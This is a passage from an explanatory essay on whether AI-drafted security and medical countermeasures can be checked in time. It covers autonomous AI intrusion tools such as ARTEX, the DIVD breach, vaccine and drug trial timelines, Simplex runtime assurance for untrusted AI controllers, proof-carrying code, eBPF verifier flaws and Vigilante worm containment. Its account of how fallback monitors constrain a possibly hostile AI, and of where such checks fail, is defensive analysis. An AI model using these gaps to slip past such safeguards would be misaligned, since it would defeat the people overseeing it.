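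Averages are harder to interpret because they depend on which flaws the compilers include and when they start the clock, so two averages for the same year can differ widely. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. It projects one minute for 2027. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, calculated an average of minus seven days for 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). A negative average means that attackers often used a flaw before there was a patch or an announcement.

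After a disclosure, the defender's main problem is usually installing a fix that already exists. Goldman's list of possible delays includes compatibility checks, backups, approvals and waiting for a maintenance window. AI could still help by drafting a temporary filter from the same comparison of old and new code that attackers use. Writing new defences during an attack matters more for zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's makers have a fix, which leave defenders no warning time. Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, with 22 in August.

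*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) had already argued that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch. It suggested that organisations might use AI to write their own patches for other companies' products, but noted that this raises questions about correctness, compatibility and liability. A company would have to settle at least some of these questions before an attack to keep them from adding to the verification latency.

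### From entry to spread

The time an attacker needs to get from a first foothold to control of the network is a better guide to how fast an attack unfolds. Recent figures come mostly from investigations of ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026 for testing an organisation's security. The user chooses a language model and sets a goal, and AI agents running on that model carry out the steps. Criminals and spies soon began using it on real targets.

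In one campaign that Google investigated, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Google's November report describes a case, probably involving AI, in which an attacker took over the most powerful account on a company's network within minutes of getting in.

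These times allow a rough test of premise 2. Suppose an alarm sounds after 15 minutes and an AI drafts a patch in 45, the average in DARPA's contest. In a four-hour intrusion, that leaves three hours for checking and deployment, which is enough for a short trial and a human review. In the 15-minute intrusion, there is no time left, because the attacker already has deep access when the alarm sounds. The three-hour estimate is generous, because the contest systems had the source code and did not have to work out what a live intruder was doing. Both intrusion times also run only until the attacker gains deep access, and irreversible harm may come earlier or later.

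Other common statistics are less useful for estimating how much time defenders have. HaystackID (2026) reports Mandiant's finding that the median time for one criminal group to hand access to another after a break-in fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The second group may still wait days before acting. Mandiant also found that intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Defenders may have had much less time than that to respond, since an intruder may steal data on the first day and stay for the rest.

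The speed of these tools does make them easier to notice. @IT describes an ARTEX intrusion that performed 27 operations in 23 seconds while checking what its stolen account could do, faster than any person would work by hand. Google expects the tools to become harder to notice, so defenders may not keep this advantage.

### From alarm to response

An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for security flaws and warns the people affected, shows what can happen after a prompt alarm. On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker using ARTEX entered DIVD's systems through two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software, Zammad. When an administrator logged in, the AI agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds, and it soon had full control of the server. Over about 26 hours it wrote 990 small programs for individual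 tasks. DIVD would expect a human attacker to write a few dozen at most. These details come from WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), a Dutch summary of the full investigation.

DIVD's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, according to WATTBA, or 19 minutes, according to Symantec's analysis. In both accounts, 19 hours went by before DIVD responded, and it needed another nine to shut the attacker out. DIVD CSIRT, the organisation's incident team, dates its case file 22 September, which fits that sequence. The attacker took almost 49,000 email addresses and the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets. DIVD had divided its network into separate sections, which kept the attacker from going deeper.

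Of the roughly 28 hours from entry to containment, the wait before anyone acted took up about two-thirds. If the response had included an hour-long check of some countermeasure, cutting that check to a minute would have shortened the whole by less than 4%. Starting at the alarm would have saved 19 hours. The time condition therefore needs another term for an organisation like this:

detection + waiting + drafting + checking + deployment < attack timescale.

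Automation could remove the wait, since an AI can start drafting a countermeasure when the alarm sounds and an automated check can approve it at three in the morning. But DIVD would have had to authorise this beforehand, and it could equally have authorised an automatic disconnection. Disconnecting the helpdesk server at the alarm would have protected whatever the attacker had not yet reached, without any new countermeasure. A drafted countermeasure would have been useful afterwards, for bringing the helpdesk back. Neither Zammad flaw had a fix when DIVD disclosed the attack. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) passed on DIVD's advice to upgrade to a version that blocked the initial break-in or take the software offline.

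DIVD's delay may be unusual, because large companies often pay people to watch for alarms overnight, which a volunteer organisation may be unable to do. EasyEquities' owner says the company closed the attacker's entry point as soon as it found the intrusion, then spent a week restoring service. Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, says in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) that the first hour should go to containment, and that organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to order it. WATTBA suggests giving part of the job to an AI that would investigate an alarm at night, close a suspicious session and wake the administrator with a report. An AI could do all of that from a prepared playbook.

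## Biological and physical threats: where the time goes

DIVD lost most of its time waiting for someone to act on an alarm. In medicine, checking takes most of the time. Researchers can design a vaccine in days but need months to find out whether it is safe and effective. In physical control systems, such as those that fly aircraft and protect power grids, some dangers leave less than a second to respond, which is too short for anyone to draft a new countermeasure.

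The medical cases below involve natural outbreaks and an inherited disease rather than attacks, but a trial would probably take about as long if someone had released the pathogen on purpose.

### A vaccine in 342 days

Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine, mRNA-1273. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a new virus, designers change the instructions and keep most of the rest of the vaccine.

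| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Researchers publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle the design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) | 65 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 139 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna reports its main result and applies for authorisation | 324 |
| 18 December | The US drug regulator, the FDA, authorises the vaccine | 342 |

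Drafting took two days, less than 1% of the total. It took another 63 days to make a batch for the trial, test it in the laboratory and get permission to inject people. Human trials and the final review took 277 days, or 81%.

Drafting was so quick partly because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. Like ClearView, they had a template to fill in, since they already knew which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape.

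The trials also helped set the vaccine's dose. *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* describes how phase 1 compared three doses, with about 15 volunteers on each. The review *mRNA vaccines* reports that 21% of the volunteers on the highest dose had severe reactions after the second injection, and phase 3 used a lower dose. Phase 2 enrolled 600 people. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* sets out the plan for phase 3, which was to give 30,000 adults at 89 sites either the vaccine or a placebo, with a second injection 28 days after the first.

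With groups of equal size, the efficacy of a vaccine is roughly

1 − (cases among the vaccinated ÷ cases among those on placebo).

Moderna counted 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 94%.

### Why the trials take months

Those 196 people had to catch Covid in their ordinary lives. Moderna reported 95 cases on 16 November and the full 196 two weeks later, because infections in the United States were rising quickly. The same trial would have taken longer in a country that had the virus under control, so a lockdown that successfully limits infections while a vaccine is developed also slows the vaccine's trial.

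Researchers could avoid this wait by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. British scientists infected the first volunteers with the Covid virus in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Such studies use small numbers of young, healthy people, so they provide little evidence of how well a vaccine protects the old and sick.

To check safety, the FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have been observed for two months after their last injection. With 28 days between injections, this meant waiting about 88 days from a typical participant's first dose, however quickly infections accumulated.

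Even a trial of this size can miss a rare harm. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 100,000, there is an 86% chance that it will injure none of 15,000 vaccinated participants. Regulators therefore keep looking for rare harms after they authorise a vaccine, when millions of people have received it.

A computer model that reliably predicted human immune responses would remove much of this delay, but nobody has one. Laboratory measurements can also mislead. In the 1960s, researchers tested a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants. It produced antibodies, but vaccinated children who later caught the virus became much sicker than unvaccinated ones, and two of the vaccinated children died.

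### A faster trial

The British RECOVERY trial showed that a careful check can be much quicker when the treatment already exists. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that the trial began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, their plan for how the trial would run. At first, hospitals randomly assigned patients to one of four drugs or to usual care alone.

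This arrangement saved time because one group of untreated patients served as the comparison for several drugs. The organisers could drop a drug once they had an answer and add another without designing a new trial. They also chose a simple main question, whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

Recruitment started on 19 March 2020. By 8 June, 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals had joined, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. Of these, 6,425 were in the test of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 received the drug and 4,321 received usual care.

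The organisers announced the result on 16 June, 98 days after submitting the protocol. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those assigned to dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those on usual care. The drug also reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator. Among patients who needed neither, slightly more died on dexamethasone, though this could have been chance. Doctors could see from these separate results which patients to treat, which they could not have learned from a simple comparison of all patients.

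The RECOVERY trial tested an existing drug, dexamethasone, so nothing had to be drafted and doctors already knew the common side effects. The trial also needed a great many patients, and deaths among them were frequent enough to give a clear answer within three months. That would not happen with a mild or rare disease.

The RECOVERY trial kept running after its first results. *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* describes how the trial stopped testing three drugs and continued with four other treatments. By the time of *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*, its organisers had published results for 14 treatments or doses, and hospitals in Asia and Africa were taking part. Researchers can add a new drug to a trial like this without first recruiting hospitals and writing a protocol,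 but they still have to wait for patients to recover or die to find out whether the drug works.

### Two emergency decisions that went wrong

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, met a weaker standard. US law lets the FDA authorise a product in an emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020, the FDA used this power to let hospitals treat some Covid patients with hydroxychloroquine outside clinical trials. The evidence came from laboratory work and small studies.

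RECOVERY announced on 5 June that the drug did not help. About 27% of patients assigned to it died within 28 days, compared with 25% on usual care. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calls the drug "probably harmful", but chance could explain a difference of this size. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, citing the risk of heart rhythm problems among its reasons.

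The US authorisation and Britain's RECOVERY trial began at nearly the same time that spring. Patients received hydroxychloroquine under both, but each patient treated in RECOVERY helped to show whether it worked. Patients treated under the US authorisation took the same risk without adding comparable evidence. An emergency authorisation can therefore delay the stricter check if patients and doctors see no reason to join a trial of a drug they can already get.

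In 1976, the US government made a different kind of mistake. In February, a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. The programme began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. It stopped in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The manufacturers had tested the vaccine on several thousand volunteers, too few to have much chance of revealing such a rare effect.

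The flu never spread widely outside the base. If it had, one case of paralysis per 100,000 might have been an acceptable risk. The trials had checked the vaccine, but the decision also depended on a forecast of a pandemic, which no vaccine trial could test. The government could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited for signs of spread before injecting anyone, as some advisers proposed.

### Approving the platform before the emergency

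Regulators can shorten the check during an emergency by assessing a product's platform beforehand. The platform is the part that stays the same from one version to the next, such as the particles that carry mRNA into cells. If a regulator already has good evidence about the platform, the developer only has to test what is new.

Manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines nearly every year without repeating a large efficacy trial. The FDA took a similar approach to Covid boosters in 2022. It told manufacturers on 30 June which variants to add and authorised the new mRNA boosters 62 days later, on 31 August. It relied on human data from the original vaccines and a closely related booster, together with animal data on the exact new formula.

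The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, sets a more ambitious goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. On Moderna's 2020 schedule, the first volunteer would receive a second injection on day 93, leaving a week for everything else. Supporters of the mission therefore want researchers to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), by the mission's own secretariat, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, describes global readiness as increasingly fragile. Health Policy Watch reports that the secretariat thinks many regions cannot meet the 100-day target.

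Gene editing is a newer example, and the product can differ for every patient. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood and can cause brain damage or death. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and their partners designed a treatment for his mutation. They tested it in cells and animals, manufactured it and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after they began. The FDA took about a week to give permission. After treatment, he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, but one patient with no comparison group cannot show how well the treatment would work in others. The FDA was also deciding about one child with few alternatives, so a mistake would not have harmed millions of healthy people.

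The hospital's team now wants to turn this case into a platform. SCGE's *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders* (2026) describes a trial with one master protocol for mutations in seven genes. The team plans to enrol about seven children and finish in September 2028. Laboratory tests must first show that the editor can correct at least one of a child's faulty gene copies. According to the hospital, the team thinks success in five to ten participants might be enough for the FDA to approve the platform. The team's lead physician, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, was more cautious, saying in a statement from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) that formal trials must still establish whether such treatments are safe and effective.

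The FDA has proposed rules for this approach in several steps. Its *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a February draft, covers individual treatments for genetic conditions with a known biological cause, where the agency considers a randomised trial typically infeasible. In June, the FDA proposed letting developers reuse manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data from earlier gene-editing products.

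The FDA's draft of 27 October, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), comes closest to advance approval of a family of countermeasures. A developer would propose an "individualized feature space" that defines how far the treatment's components may vary, support it with clinical data, and set laboratory criteria for safety and activity. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that the developer could then usually add new versions within these limits using laboratory evidence alone. The FDA would still expect clinical data if laboratory results do not reliably predict a particular version's effects in patients. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* quotes officials who say the approach would spare developers additional trials.

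Only some of the evidence carries over from one version to the next. BioSpace's *Reusing data could cut R&D costs and greatly increase gene editing's reach* describes an industry group's advice to keep the delivery particle and formulation fixed so that developers can reuse the evidence about them. But the molecule that guides the editor to its target changes with each mutation. Developers have to test each new guide because it might direct the editor to the wrong place in the genome, even if the particle carrying it has an excellent safety record.

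These are drafts, and the October one covers only diseases caused by known faults in single genes, so it would not cover an unfamiliar virus. Still, the feature space shows how a regulator could prepare a check in advance, as IBM did for computer virus signatures.

### AI-designed antibodies

AI can save more drafting time on some medicines than it could have saved on Moderna's vaccine, which took two days to draft. Antibody treatments, for example, usually take longer to find. In 2020, Eli Lilly took about three months to get from a recovered patient's blood sample to the first human dose of bamlanivimab, an antibody against Covid. The drug received emergency authorisation 161 days after that dose.

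In 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that its AI had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. For half the targets, at least one design bound, and the company went from design to laboratory test in about two weeks. The same year, a Stanford-led group used a team of AI agents to adapt nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to newer Covid variants. The agents proposed 92 designs, and laboratory tests found that two of them bound better to a newer variant.

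A molecule that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, and avoid provoking a dangerous immune reaction or binding to something it shouldn't. AI-designed antibodies and vaccines therefore still need human trials. Better designs might fail less often, which would save time over several attempts, but the successful design would still have to go through trials.

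An AI's speed may be more useful when a virus changes. In April 2021, the FDA withdrew its authorisation for using bamlanivimab alone because resistant variants had become common. An AI could quickly propose a modified antibody for such variants, and regulators might accept less new evidence for it if they already knew the original well.

### Simplex: checking whether the fallback can take over

Protective relays on a high-voltage power line typically disconnect a short circuit within about a tenth of a second. As with Slammer, engineers have to prepare the response beforehand.

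An AI can still run the equipment from moment to moment if a trusted system can take over in time. Engineers have used a design called the Simplex architecture for this since the 1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define the admissible states, in which the system meets all its safety constraints and operating limits.
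2. They build a simple fallback controller and prove which states are recoverable. From any recoverable state, the fallback can keep the system admissible indefinitely.
3. The unverified controller, which may be an AI, proposes an action.
4. A verified decision module works out where the system could be by the next check if it allows the action.
5. If all those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

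These definitions follow *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the check covers the case where the unverified controller runs for one interval and the safety controller runs from then on. If the system starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leaves it in one, it stays recoverable.

For example, take a car approaching a wall. The fallback controller does nothing except brake. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the car's speed, b the deceleration when it brakes, a the greatest acceleration the AI can command and Δ the time until the next check. The AI may keep driving only if

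d > vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the distance the car could travel before the next check. The last term gives its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Time until the next check | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| 0 (continuous checking) | 10.0 metres |
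| 0.1 seconds | 11.6 metres |
| 1 second | 28.4 metres |

The effect of verification latency is therefore easy to calculate in this case. Checking once a second keeps the car as safe as checking ten times a second, but the AI has to give up control almost 17 metres earlier.

The decision module checks only whether the car could still recover after the AI's action, not whether the action is a good one. Judging that would require knowing where the car is going, what the other drivers intend and perhaps why the AI chose the action. The recoverability check uses only the car's position and speed, the limits of its engine and the behaviour of one simple fallback that engineers have already studied. The calculation is the same even if the AI is badly trained or hostile.

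### Giving the AI more room

The main drawback is that the fallback often takes over too early, because engineers have to calculate the recoverable states in advance and leave out any they are unsure about. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the unverified controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the fallback's safe region. If the proof covers only half the states from which braking would work, the AI cannot operate in the other half.

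Computers can narrow this gap by doing some of the calculation while the system runs. Real-time reachability calculates all the states a system could reach from its current state within a short period. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports that this method greatly enlarges the region where the unverified controller may act. In a 2014 demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, the usable region was 227% larger than with an earlier method.

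*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applied the method to one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The computer calculated everywhere the car could go in the next few moments. If that area overlapped with an obstacle or with anywhere an opposing car could reach, a controller built to avoid collisions took over. Jäger and colleagues let a robot choose among several fallbacks and construct the safe region for its current circumstances. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when its unverified controller had learned by imitating examples.

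The US Air Force has used automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its fallback, a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system takes control only when the manoeuvre is about to become too late. It doesn't try to judge whether a dive makes sense, since fighter pilots often have good reasons to dive. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the resulting dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

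That record comes from undamaged aircraft whose behaviour engineers know well. A proof of recoverability also depends on knowing how the system behaves. If ice or sabotage halved the car's braking power, it would need 20 metres to stop instead of 10, and the decision module would let the AI drive too close to the wall. False sensor readings could have the same effect. A novel attack may well damage the parts the fallback relies on.

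The Simplex question is also useful outside physical control. A company can often run an untested web filter if it can remove the filter quickly and the filter would do little harm before then. Removing the filter does not recover stolen data, though, so the company would need a different fallback against theft. Medicine usually has no equivalent, because doctors cannot take back an injected vaccine and can only treat its effects. Researchers therefore need a trial to answer the harder question of whether the vaccine is safe.

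Physical attacks can also have a slower phase that leaves time to draft a new response. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Operators restored power by hand over several hours. Once a breaker starts to open, there is no time to draft a way to stop it, but an AI could have helped to draft a restoration plan during those hours.

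The table compares times across the three domains. In the physical row, drafting happens before the attack, so only the recoverability check has to fit within the attack timescale.

| Domain | Drafting time | Checking time | Attack timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5 to 45 minutes for a software patch, including some testing | 10 seconds for ClearView's trial; 12 hours for Wang and colleagues' fuzzing | About 10 minutes for Slammer to spread; 15 minutes to 4 hours for some intruders to gain deep access |
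| Biology, new vaccine | 2 days for mRNA-1273, from an existing template | 277 days of human trials and review, after 63 days of manufacturing and preparation | Weeks to months, with deaths accumulating throughout |
| Biology, existing drug | None | 98 days for dexamethasone in RECOVERY, from protocol to result | Weeks to months, but often only days for a patient who is already severely ill |
| Physical control | None during the event; engineers design the fallback months or years earlier | A fraction of a second, repeated while the system runs | Milliseconds to seconds |

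## Countermeasures that carry a proof

The Simplex design is quick in an emergency because engineers finish the difficult proof beforehand and leave only a short calculation to do at the time. A countermeasure drafted during an attack has no proof prepared in advance, but the defender can require whoever writes the draft to supply one. Checking that proof usually takes the defender far less time than finding it would. This is the most promising case for premise 4, that the gate catches bad drafts, because a proof covers every input.

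### Proof-carrying code

Two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked out this division of labour in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted users to be able to run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, the core that has full access to the machine. A faulty or malicious program there could corrupt everything else. Their procedure has five steps:

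1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It defines what the code may do, what the receiver promises about the conditions when the code starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer writes the code and derives from it a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of that statement and sends it with the code.
4. The receiver derives the statement again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
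5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the code with no further safety checks.

The receiver does not have to trust the producer, because step 4 starts from the code itself. If someone alters the code in transit, the statement will normally change and the proof will no longer match it. If the altered code still passes, it obeys the policy. The producer could therefore be an AI of unknown quality or even an attacker.

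One of their examples is a kernel that keeps a table with two words of memory for each user, a tag and a piece of data. The user's code may read both words but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Let a be the address of the tag, a + 8 the address of the data and m[a] the tag's value. For a short program that adds one to the data when it is allowed to, the receiver has to see a proof that, for every a and every state of memory,

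P ⇒ read(a) ∧ read(a + 8) ∧ (m[a] ≠ 0 ⇒ write(a + 8)).

Here P stands for the kernel's promises, ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The formula follows almost directly from the promises, so the proof is short. Most of it deals with the program's roundabout way of calculating addresses. The receiver checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

The main experiment used packet filters, programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was certain to finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the processor's own instructions.

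| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 1.07 ms |
| IP packets and address lookups between two networks | 47 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets sent to one port | 28 | 1.71 ms |

These times come from a 175-megahertz computer. The usual alternative at the time was to interpret each filter and check its memory accesses for every packet, which made filters about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the university's network, the fourth filter had saved as much time as its one-off proof check took.

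The policy contains no rule about which packets a filter should accept. A filter that rejected everything could have carried a perfectly valid proof.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Necula and Lee's program for finding proofs, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than checking the proof. At first it also got stuck on simple facts of arithmetic, which a programmer had to supply.

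Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the search involves so many choices. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and ten rules look applicable at each one. A blind search faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, while the checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 steps follows from earlier ones. Good judgement about which rule to try shortens the search enormously, and an AI can help supply it. But no method can settle, for every possible program, whether it meets its specification, so a search may run for hours without revealing whether a proof exists.

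Checking can also be slow when a proof is very long or a single step requires a large calculation. Rechecking the whole proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, takes hours, although a small change affects only part of it.

The verification latency of a proof-based gate can be a few milliseconds if the proof counts as part of the draft. The defender still has to wait for the proof search, which uses up the attack timescale, and a fast checker alone does not shorten that search.

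### The verifier inside Linux

Linux has a widely used relative of this system called eBPF. It lets an administrator load a small program into a running kernel, for example to drop hostile packets before the rest of the system processes them. Since 2018, Cloudflare has turned some of its rules against floods of junk traffic into eBPF programs, so some real countermeasures already have to pass this kind of check.

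The kernel's verifier checks an eBPF program without needing a proof from the program's author. It traces the paths the program could take and calculates the range of values each variable could hold. It accepts the program only if every path ends, every memory access stays within bounds, the program never reads memory it has not filled, and it calls only permitted functions.

The verifier has to find the argument for safety as well as check it. It therefore rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove them safe, and it stops after examining a million instructions. Programmers often have to rewrite correct code, perhaps by adding an unnecessary size check, until the verifier accepts it. An AI could do this rewriting quickly. But as with the 1996 filters, the verifier would also accept a program that drops every packet.

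Necula and Lee's proof checker took about five pages of C. By 2024, the main file of the Linux verifier had grown to around 20,000 lines. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used a mistake in the verifier to take full control of an Ubuntu computer from an ordinary user account. After certain comparisons, the verifier calculated the wrong range for a number, so it approved a program that could read and write outside its own memory. In 2023, Google researchers found another mistake, in a shortcut that lets the verifier skip paths resembling ones it has already examined. This mistake also let an approved program overwrite the kernel's memory.

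Major Linux distributions now let only administrators load eBPF programs by default, which keeps most attackers from reaching the verifier. This restriction would not help much with an AI that drafts defensive filters, because the AI would need administrator permission to do its job.

Proof-carrying code removes much of this complexity by moving the search for a proof out of the checker. But the program that derives the statement to be proved must also be correct. Andrew Appel of Princeton pointed out in 2001 that in a commercial version for Java, this program ran to 23,000 lines of C.

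### Vigilante

In proof-carrying code, the proof is about the countermeasure. Vigilante, a system designed to stop worms that exploit unknown flaws, instead requires evidence about the attack. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge presented it in 2005 and described it more fully in 2008.

A few computers act as detectors. Each runs a modified copy of a program, such as a database server. The copy marks every byte that arrives from the network and tracks the marks as it copies the data. The detector raises an alarm when marked data is about to run as code, determine which instruction runs next or control a sensitive function. This method caught all three real worms and all 18 artificial attacks in the tests. But it made the database respond 51 times more slowly, so it is suited to decoys and spare machines.

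The detector then sends out a self-certifying alert, which contains the attack messages and the position of the bytes that give the attacker control. Each receiver starts the program in a sandbox, replaces those bytes in the messages so that they lead to a harmless function named Verified, and sends the messages to the program. If Verified runs, the attacker could have run their own code. If it has not run by a deadline, the receiver discards the alert. Machines check an alert before passing it on, so forged alerts do not spread, although checking takes time.

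After a successful check, the receiver suspends the vulnerable program and derives a filter. It replays the attack and records each test the program applies to the message before it fails. The filter blocks messages that would pass the same tests. For Slammer, the looser of two filters blocks any message that starts with a byte of value 4 and continues with non-zero bytes up to the place where the worm takes control. Even a complete rewrite of the worm's code would not get it past this filter.

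Costa and colleagues timed the steps for Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, another worm from 2003. The times are averages in milliseconds.

| Worm | Create the alert | Verify it once | From worm's arrival to verification at the fifth machine | Derive the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 18 | 10 | 79 | 24 |
| Blaster | 206 | 18 | 305 | 273 |
| Code Red | 2,667 | 75 | 3,044 | 3,402 |

For the fourth column, a detector passed the alert through three other machines to a vulnerable one, and every machine checked it. Adding the time to derive the filters brings the total to about a tenth of a second for Slammer and 6.4 seconds for Code Red. Installing the filters took less than half a millisecond. The suspension is a temporary measure that lasts a few seconds at worst.

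These tests ran on a small laboratory network, so the researchers simulated 500,000 machines to estimate what would happen on the internet. An alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach nearly all the vulnerable machines. Slammer at full speed would have grown by only about 23% in that time. With one detector for every thousand susceptible machines, the worms infected less than 5% of the vulnerable population. Some infections are unavoidable, because a worm that picks targets at random would reach around a thousand susceptible machines, on average, before it hit a detector.

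Vigilante could therefore have met the time condition against Slammer, unlike the slower drafting systems. Its method was ready in advance, but nobody had to know the flaw beforehand. Checking speed still mattered, because an alert passes through about five machines and each one has to check it. When the researchers raised the time for one check from 100 milliseconds to one second, containment became less effective and much less predictable.

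A verified alert firmly establishes that the program on this machine, with its current settings, has a flaw that lets these messages take control of it. It does not show that the filter will stop other ways of reaching the flaw. Nor does it show that the host will serve every user as before, and the host serves no one while the program is suspended.

There is a good but separate argument for the filter. Any message that the stricter of the two filters blocks could have exploited the program in the state it was in during the replay, so Costa and colleagues say this filter has no false positives. The looser filter catches more variants, and suspicious messages that match only this one go to the slow detector to be checked. Even the looser filter missed a Code Red variant that had a plus sign where the original had an X. An attacker could also evade the filters by splitting a message into fragments.

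Vigilante checks only the alert, because each host generates the filter itself using a fixed and fairly simple algorithm. If an AI wrote the filter instead, the alert would still show that the defender had a reason to act, but the filter would need its own check.

### AI and the cost of finding proofs

For a long time, proofs took too much work to be used in ordinary software. seL4 consists of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof that it behaves as specified took about 20 person-years, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 52% of 660 important theorems about seL4. The best earlier result was 27%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems.

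Larger models have since done much better. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Code on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas, the intermediate statements used to build larger proofs, and asked the AI to write new proofs without internet access. After each failed attempt, the Coq proof checker returned the error and the part still to be proved. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt. Earlier AI provers had managed between 12% and 48% on collections of mostly easier theorems.

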